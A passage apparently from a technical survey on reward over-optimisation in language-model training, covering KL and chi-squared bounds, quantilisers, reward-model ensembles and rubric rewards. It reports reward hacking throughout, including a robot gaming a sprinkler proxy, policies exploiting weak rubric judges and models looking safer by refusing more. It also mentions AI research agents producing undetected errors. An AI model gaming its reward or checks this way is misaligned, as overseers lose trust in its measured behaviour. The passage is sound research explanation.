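The methods so far rely on people to correct the proxy. Another possibility is to build a system that does not take its proxy literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. Designers usually have certain training situations in mind and choose a reward that works well in those. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper on the method, states the central assumption: designers are likely to choose a proxy if it leads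 to behaviour with high true value in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) · P(true reward)

For example, suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on dry ground with a reward that subtracts one point per metre travelled. The robot later comes to a patch of mud, which the reward does not mention. If it took the reward literally, it would treat mud as harmless and drive through. Under inverse reward design, the robot's estimate of how harmful mud is stays the same, because the designer would have had no reason to mention mud when there was none in training, however harmful it was. If the robot estimates that crossing is equally likely to lose 0 or 10 points, the average penalty is 5, so it should go around if that would lose only 2.

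If there had been mud on the shortest training route, the robot would have driven through it, and a designer who minded would probably have changed the reward. The omission of mud from the reward would then be evidence that mud is harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimate the true reward, then plan cautiously in new environments. Their experiments suggest that this reduces the side effects of badly specified rewards. The method needs a set of possible true rewards, each with a prior probability, and it cannot protect a lost property that none of them includes. It also assumes that the designer would have noticed bad behaviour in training. If a developer never checked whether a model admits uncertainty, the method could wrongly treat the omission as evidence that such admissions don't matter.

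### Noticing a loss

A reviewer who sees nothing wrong will keep the proxy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which AI systems that do alignment research may produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems spot, especially in tasks without clear criteria for success. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they had not. This is worse than finding no solution, because then they would at least know they had failed.

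Developers can check for declines by running the original and trained models on the same tests, including tests of properties that the proxy does not measure. They can also audit a sample of answers with a more expensive judge. These checks find only the declines that the tests or the judge can detect, and they become less independent once developers use the results to guide training.

When developers use a held-out test to choose a training method, the chosen method tends to look better than it is, partly because of noise. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and the test measures each with a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation). The method with the highest score will appear, on average, about 8 points better than it is. If developers use the test only to choose among three finalists, the expected exaggeration is about 2.5 points. Repeated use can also favour methods that do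 well because of the test's particular format or subject matter. Once a held-out test has influenced enough decisions, it is in effect part of the proxy, and developers need a new test.

### Repairing failures that already have tests

Developers can often reduce a failure when they have good tests for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to repair ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions.

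Chen and colleagues kept two further checks. They used a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they recognised made it a validation set rather than a final test. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for the final test also reduced almost all the failures in Petri and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

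The number of benchmarks that agents optimised made a large difference. When they optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model processes), the best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Adding one test to the objective can therefore improve the score on that test without repairing the property it is meant to measure.

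Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit, where lower is safer. The winning method reduced this to 5.7, but a mid-ranked method reduced it further, to 5.4. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they could not tell whether the benefit had levelled off or was still growing slowly.

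### Which side effects the researchers checked

Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. This ruled out a collapse but allowed smaller losses. Instruction following declined in all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method still passed because, with 200 prompts, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

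No single drop was large enough to be conclusive, but all ten results fell, which is hard to explain by chance. If the repairs had no effect on instruction following and the results were independent, this would happen only once in 1,024 cases. The results were not fully independent, since every model answered the same prompts and some repairs started from the same model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. A developer who made such repairs one after another would need to compare each result with the original model, because a loss of ten points could go unnoticed in every round if each result were compared only with the previous one.

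Each of these runs measured only one failure, so a repair could have worsened another failure without lowering its own score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two week-long searches that optimised Petri scores for ten kinds of harm together, using larger models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Average harm on Petri's ten-point scale fell from 6.2 to 4.9 in the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 in the larger one, and all ten kinds declined in both. But Petri was now the training objective, so it no longer provided an independent test.

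Optimising the new objective could also reduce helpfulness, because a model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. The researchers therefore rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. In the search on the smaller model, this check accounted for 69 of 73 rejections. The highest-scoring model had more than twice the safety score of the best accepted one but failed the check, so without it the search would have selected a model that had become less helpful.

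The researchers had anticipated that loss and could measure it. They acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not test, and they did not check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. For failures that are new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for the agents to optimise.

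## Limiting how far the model may move

The automated repairs at the end of the previous section needed a test for each failure. A limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy needs no such tests, because a small change in the probabilities of answers can only slightly change the average of any property of those answers. The limit therefore also covers properties that nobody has named. But the guarantee is strong only at very short distances, and training often moves the policy much further.

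### One bound for every property

Give every answer a score from 0 to 1 for some property, such as whether it admits uncertainty where it should. If training moves a tenth of the policy's probability from some answers to others, the average score changes by at most 0.1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much probability can have moved at a given KL divergence. It follows that

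change in average score ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2)

At 0.02 nats, the average of any such property can change by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which allows a property found in every answer to disappear from all of them.

Best-of-n reaches that point quickly. The last column below shows the largest change best-of-n can actually cause. This change occurs when every answer below a certain proxy score has the property and no answer above that score does.

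| Draws | KL (nats) | Pinsker's limit | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | none | 0.99 |

Reinforcement learning can move the model much further. The policies of Wolf and his co-authors reached 200 nats, where the bound gives no protection. Staying within 0.02 nats takes a strong penalty. If proxy scores span one point, a penalty coefficient β of 2.5 is enough to keep the exact optimum that close.

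The KL divergence in the bound is the total for a whole answer, so even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Variety is a property of a set of answers. Ten independent answers have ten times the divergence of one, so the bound on their variety is about three times looser.

A limit on the average divergence from the reference policy can also allow a large relative increase in a rare failure. For example, if the reference policy reveals private information in 1% of its answers, a limit of 0.02 nats would allow that share to rise to 3.6%.

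The bound applies only to the prompts on which developers measure the distance. A model that has hardly moved on mathematics problems may still have moved a long way on dangerous requests, so fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

The bound is compatible with the heavy-tailed failures Kwa and colleagues described, because it applies only to properties with a fixed range, and the proxy scores in those failures have no upper limit.

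### When the reference moves too

Developers who train in rounds can measure distance from the original model or from the latest one. Wu and colleagues mention both options for the reference in their penalty, and note that using the previous round's policy limits the size of a single update. This does not limit the total change, because each round can move a property by up to √(KL/2) from where the last round left it. Ten rounds of 0.02 nats each allow ten changes of 0.1, which together are enough to lose the property entirely.

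The sum is only an upper limit, but the true worst case is nearly as bad. Suppose 95% of the original model's answers have some property, and each round moves as much probability away from those answers as a limit of 0.02 nats per round permits. After ten rounds, only about 12% of answers would have the property. If the limit were instead measured from the original model, the share could never fall below 90%, no matter how many rounds followed.

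In this example, the final policy's KL divergence from the original is 2.3 nats, though the divergences of the ten individual steps add up to only 0.2 nats. When steps go in the same direction, as they would if every round's reward model shared a bias, the divergence from the original grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Developers still have a reason to move the reference, because a fixed one eventually stops progress. ProRL (2025), a method from Nvidia for long reinforcement-learning runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy to keep the KL penalty from dominating training. Each replacement lets the policy move further from the original model. Developers using this method can still record that distance and run broader tests whenever it passes a set total. The restarts described earlier avoid this accumulated drift but cost more.

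WARP (2024), a method from Google DeepMind, uses a running average of the policy's weights as the reference during training, so the reference moves gradually. Developers then merge several separately trained policies and move the result part of the way back towards the starting model. The earlier expansion in parameter changes suggests that moving back should help if the unmeasured property was at a local maximum at the start, because going halfway back then removes about three quarters of the damage but only about half of the proxy gain. If the property falls in proportion to the distance moved, going halfway back removes half of each, which is no better than training less. Merging averages out changes that differ between runs but keeps those they share, including any caused by a common flaw in the reward model.

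### A guaranteed gain from a correlated proxy

Pinsker's bound treats all movement alike. A developer who knows how closely the proxy tracks the true objective can sometimes guarantee an improvement. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan derive such a guarantee using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y), with the sum over all answers y

The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL when rare answers become common. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, each unit of its new probability adds 6.9 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to χ².

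Measure the true reward V and the proxy P in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Both then average zero there and have a variance of 1. Let r be their correlation, which must be positive. The part of the proxy that true reward does not explain is D = P − rV. Under the reference policy it averages zero and its variance is 1 − r². Under the new policy its average is

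Σ (π − π₀) · D = Σ [(π − π₀)/√π₀] · [√π₀ · D] ≤ √χ² · √(1 − r²)

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. The average of D is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy rises by 0.5 standard deviations. The term under the square root is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, so its root is 0.3 and the true reward rises by at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. With the same χ², the guaranteed gain falls to 0.125 if the proxy rises by 0.4, and to zero if it rises by 0.3.

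The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality also limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the largest proxy gain that any policy could achieve at this distance is 0.5. The guarantee is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This fraction is 60% when r is 0.8 and 95% when r is 0.3, so a weak proxy guarantees an improvement only if the policy's proxy gain is close to the maximum.

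For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of r = 0.8 between proxy and true reward, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.27 standard deviations with two draws. It peaks at about 0.45 with five or six draws and disappears after about 20. True reward may keep rising with more draws, as it does when true reward and proxy are jointly normal, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees a gain.

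Staying at the reference policy guarantees a gain of zero, so choosing the policy with the highest guaranteed gain cannot lower true reward. But it may not raise true reward even when a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both proxy and true reward, but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain.

The developer also needs to know r, and can estimate it by having judges carefully assess a sample of the reference policy's answers, though the estimate will only account for properties that the judges notice. The guarantee is for total true reward, so one property could still fall while others rise. The same inequality protects individual properties more weakly, because it limits the change in any property's average to at most √χ² times that property's standard deviation, or half a standard deviation in the example.

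### Measuring distance in states visited

Unlike a chatbot that answers a single prompt, an agent makes many choices in sequence, and small changes to each can add up. Suppose an agent accidentally leaves a good state 1% of the time at each step, and training raises this to 2%. The two policies differ by only 0.004 nats per step, but after 100 steps, the chance that the agent is still in the good state is 37% under the old policy and 13% under the new one.

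Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every penalty on the average difference in action probabilities, however strong, there is an environment in which the penalised objective rises while true reward falls. Limiting the total difference over a whole episode would still rule this out, by Pinsker's inequality, but the difference allowed at each step would shrink as episodes grew longer.

Their own method compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, the same frequencies used in the geometric account of Goodhart's law. The guarantee above holds with these frequencies in place of answer probabilities. The researchers train a second network to tell which policy a state came from, and use its confidence to estimate how much more often the new policy visits that state. For a chatbot that gives one answer to a prompt, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent.

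The researchers tested both kinds of limit on proxies that lead to bad behaviour when optimised without one. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and self-driving cars raise it by blocking a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway moves freely. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In a pandemic simulation, it omits the political cost of some decisions. In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes but can also score by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

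| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no limit | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the KL penalty on actions improved little or not at all on the reference policy. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference but drove patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Whether the penalty applied to states or actions mattered more here than which divergence it used. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited achieved a true reward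 of −10.2, better than any χ² penalty.

The researchers also tested RLHF, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. Unrestricted training lowered this score from 16.4 to 9.2, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best χ² penalty to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is too small to show which divergence is better for language models, though results with the χ² penalty varied less between runs.

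All these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could not measure true reward would have to choose the strength some other way and might do worse. The χ² penalty was less sensitive to this choice, and the theory suggests starting at √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy.

### Chi-squared limits in preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same divergence to training on a fixed set of preference comparisons. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation, changes one part of DPO. Let z be the ratio π/π₀ for an answer. DPO treats β · log z as the answer's implied reward, and the new method uses

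β · (z + log z)

The extra z limits much more tightly how far an answer's probability can rise. If rewards range over R points, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy multiply that probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the new formula, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

As described earlier, DPO can let a policy move most of its probability to an answer no judge saw. The new method addresses this weakness. Its proof assumes that the implied rewards of any two answers differ by a limited amount. Under that assumption, an answer with a tiny starting probability has to stay rare, even if the judges' data don't constrain its probability.

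The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π* that one might have wanted. With n comparisons and the best choice of β, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

√(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies the method can choose from and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the reference policy's answers cover those of π*. It is the average of π*/π₀ over the answers π* gives, which equals 1 + χ² in the definition used above. If π* gives only the better half of the reference policy's answers, C is 2. If it gives only the best hundredth, C is 100, and the same accuracy takes 50 times as many comparisons. For DPO, the number of comparisons needed can depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if the policy one wants is well covered.

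The guarantee has a large constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer does not know. For a property the judges ignore, the only protection is the limit on how much more likely any answer can become.

### Choosing at random from the best fraction

The *quantilisers* that Cross and colleagues suggested impose such a limit directly. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser of the proxy score.

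Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest become impossible. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under π₀

A quantiliser limits how often a harm occurs even if nobody has identified that harm. Suppose the reference policy causes some serious harm in one answer out of 1,000. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser causes it in at most one answer in 100. If developers then use the quantiliser as the reference for a second round with q = 0.1, the harm can be up to 100 times as frequent as under the original policy, or one answer in ten, and after a third round it could occur in every answer.

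A quantiliser with q = 0.1 is 2.3 nats from the reference policy, too far for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything. The 1/q bound is still useful if the harm is rare under the reference policy, but it does little to protect desirable properties that are common. If 90% of the reference policy's answers are candid, the quantiliser could pick all its answers from the other 10%.

Best-of-10 has the same bound on expected harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.1, because a harmful answer is at most ten times as likely to appear among ten draws as in one. The answer it selects is at the 91st percentile of proxy scores on average, whereas the quantiliser's is at the 95th. This agrees with Taylor's result that quantilisers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm.

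*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the proxy can also underrate actions. If the proxy never underrates actions, and overrates those of the reference policy by k on average, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. This guarantee fails if underrating is unlimited. Suppose the reference policy chooses two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and one with a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the proxy rates the harmful action higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 always chooses it.

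Carey also tested quantilisers trained on recordings of people playing three simple games, each with a proxy that is easy to game. In one, the aim was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning, so a maximiser leaned over and fell. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three games. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the recordings only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One possible reason is that filtering leaves few recordings to learn from. For example, the top tenth of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38.

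A quantiliser is only as safe as its reference distribution. A language model asked to act as a good and capable person is a natural choice, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that it may occasionally imitate someone who only claims to be good. A smaller q makes such rare cases more likely to be selected. It also requires more sampling, because picking from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws for each answer. One commenter on the post considers an unsafe reference distribution a more serious problem than the 1/q factor, and suggests training a second model on the selected answers to avoid the repeated draws.

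Limiting each action separately can still allow a large change over a sequence of decisions. An agent that picks from the better half of its actions at each of ten steps could make a particular harmful sequence 1,024 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that instead chooses a policy for the whole sequence under a single limit on expected cost. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it requires a finite list of states and actions.

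### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The bounds so far apply to prompts or states on which someone measures the distance. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that distance on the training task also predicts how much a model's earlier abilities decline. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used supervised training on correct examples, and others used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

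To find the cause, the researchers used a small image classifier that they could train to completion many times. They first taught it to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then continued training on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. The KL divergence from the original model to the new one, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, while changes in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. This is the reverse of the KL direction used elsewhere in this section, but in the classifier the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

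Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does because the model learns from its own answers. If the model answers correctly half the time, the nearest policy that is always correct doubles the probability of each correct answer, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this nearest policy. A supervised example may be correct but written in a way the model would almost never use. If only a thousandth of the model's correct answers look like the examples, imitating them adds another 6.9 nats.

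Two further experiments support this explanation. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also learns from wrong answers. In the classifier, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Developers who prefer supervised training could therefore reduce forgetting by choosing correct examples to which the model already assigns high probability.

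This is a correlation, and the researchers do not know why moving the model further when training on one task harms its abilities on another. They tested language models on knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following, but not on refusals or calibration. Reinforcement learning moves the model less than supervised training does for the same gain, but a long run can still move it very far.

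### The price of staying close

Pinsker's inequality applies to desired changes too. If true quality is scored from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.02 nats keeps it from rising by more than 0.1. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems and its developers want it to solve 90%. The new policy has to be at least 1.8 nats from the old one. At that distance, Pinsker's inequality allows any other property to change by up to 0.94. A sharper inequality would not help much, because at least 80% of the probability has to move from wrong answers to right ones. A property that was common among the wrong answers and rare among the right ones could therefore fall by 0.8.

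In the traffic and glucose simulations run by Laidlaw and colleagues, training with a χ² penalty on states and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, perhaps because the best policy there is very different from the reference policy.

Distance limits work best when the reference policy is already good. If its true reward is close to the best possible, any policy guaranteed to do no worse is at least as close. If the reference policy is poor, developers have to let the model move far from it, and to protect other properties they must then control which behaviours change as well as how much.

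## Using several measures and setting thresholds

To control which behaviours change, developers need more information about each answer. They can score it with several reward models, so that one model's mistakes matter less, or measure several properties separately and require a minimum score on each.

### Averaging reward models

Suppose k reward models score the same answer. Each score has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ², and dividing by k² gives

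variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

The first term comes from errors the models share, and adding models does not reduce it. The second comes from errors specific to each model and shrinks as k grows. If ρ is 0.5, five models bring the variance down to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Five models with independent errors would bring it down to 0.2σ².

In the earlier example with normally distributed true values and errors, averaging five reward models with ρ = 0.5 would raise the average true value of the best of 1,000 answers from 2.29 to 2.56. Averaging infinitely many would raise it to 2.65, compared with 3.24 for a perfect proxy.

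Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, under assumptions they call mild, the gap between training on the average of n reward models and training on the true reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The gap can close completely only if the models' errors cancel out. If every model overrates long answers, for example, the average will too.

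### Penalising disagreement

Developers can also combine the scores more cautiously, by taking the lowest one or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ · variance of the scores

The table applies these rules to three answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
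| B | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

One of the five models overrates B so badly that the mean still ranks B above A, while the two cautious rules rank A first. If all five models overrate a poor answer, C, every rule chooses C.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

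−β · log(average of exp(−Rᵢ/β))

This formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β goes to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the formula gives B a score of 1.22, whereas the variance penalty gives it −1.52, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, although with five models the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

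### Two early experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and used them to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons and served as the gold standard. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree on about that share of comparisons.

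With best-of-n and up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Four models did about as well as five. This is consistent with the formula, in which adding a fifth model lowers the error variance only from 0.625σ² to 0.6σ² when ρ = 0.5.

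This was a favourable test for ensembles. The flipped labels were random, and the rest came from the same model that measured success, so the data contained no consistent bias for all five models to learn.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models of a given size for a task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

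In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, an ensemble whose members had different pretraining beat the starting policy 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the other rules for combining scores. It also requires the models' scores to be comparable. Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model may score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, and its score would then always be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps scores centred near zero.

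Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When they trained a model to write factually consistent news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Such summaries contain fewer mistakes because they contain less information, and the reward did not measure how informative they were.

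Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal shared errors like these. In the model above, the expected variance between reward models is (1 − ρ)σ², which excludes the shared part of the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models err in the same way.

### Later work on uncertainty

Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some versions in which the reward models share most of their network, and others that average several models' parameters into one. The 2023 results on pretraining suggest that sharing a network would make the reward models' errors more correlated.

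Cautious scoring can also lower quality. In the rent-seeking study, training on the lower of two proxies' scores gave worse answers than training on a single proxy. Wolf and his co-authors gained little from combining reward models across rounds when those models were small.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a penalty for best-of-n that does not depend on disagreement between reward models. It lowers each answer's reward by an estimate of uncertainty, which should be small for answers typical of the reference policy and large for unusual ones. This could catch an error that every reward model shares if the answer looks unusual. But it would also penalise an unusually good answer, and it could miss the loss of a property when the answers stay typical. For example, a policy could stop admitting uncertainty without producing anything atypical, because confident answers are common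 under most reference policies.

### Rubrics with many criteria

A rubric scores an answer on several criteria. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's verdicts. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

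A stronger judge did not compensate for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain, which Mahmoud and colleagues point out are easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

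They also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal measures how much less probability the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. The signal tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. But with the strong judge, it kept improving until near the end of training, even though the final models lost to their starting models in comparisons without a rubric. The signal therefore doesn't detect declines in properties the rubric omits.

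If developers combine the criteria in a weighted sum, an answer that fails to tell a patient to go to hospital can regain the lost points with easy, unnecessary advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests an alternative that divides the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, and the policy meets the two easy ones 90% of the time and the critical one 20% of the time. Under a weighted sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If the reward requires all three criteria to be met, and the policy meets them independently, the same increase adds 0.081 when it is in the critical criterion's rate and 0.018 when it is in an easy one's.

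The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Coverage in the table is the score on a medical benchmark's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
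| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered between 32% and 38% of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none, and a KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. The researchers attribute much of the remaining loss to the fact that the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material in one group can make up for a failure in another. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, may also contribute.

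Other methods change the list of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, which makes a fixed list harder to exploit but cannot add missing criteria.

### Replacing a fixed weight with a floor

A weighted sum can also stop protecting a property as the policy improves. Suppose helpfulness h and candour c compete for space in an answer, so that h² + c² can be at most 100. Maximising h + 0.75c then gives h = 8 and c = 6. Now suppose the policy learns to be twice as helpful in the same space, so the limit becomes (h/2)² + c² ≤ 100.

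| Situation | Helpfulness | Candour | Weight on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| After it, fixed weight | 18.7 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| After it, candour at least 6 | 16 | 6 | 1.5 |

With a fixed weight, candour falls because giving it up now buys more helpfulness. The alternative is to maximise helpfulness while keeping candour at 6 or above. Training then uses the objective

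h + μ · (c − 6)

where μ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that changes during training. The policy is updated to raise this objective. Meanwhile, μ rises whenever candour is below 6 and falls towards zero whenever it is above. In the example it settles at 0.75 before the improvement and at 1.5 afterwards.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used thresholds to prevent over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations and scored its replies on two measures. One was how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other was whether the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging several other measures of wording and variety. This average rose with each score up to a certain level, which they call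 a *proxy point*, and then fell.

Their two best methods kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring both scores to reach their proxy points. One method treated these points as floors, while the other treated them as exact targets and allowed negative multipliers, so that training pushed a score back down if it went too high. Both outperformed PPO with a fixed weighted sum. Exact targets did slightly better than floors by the end, perhaps because the intent score overshot its floor. Exact targets also gave more stable results than fixed weights when training ran three times as long.

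### Finding the thresholds

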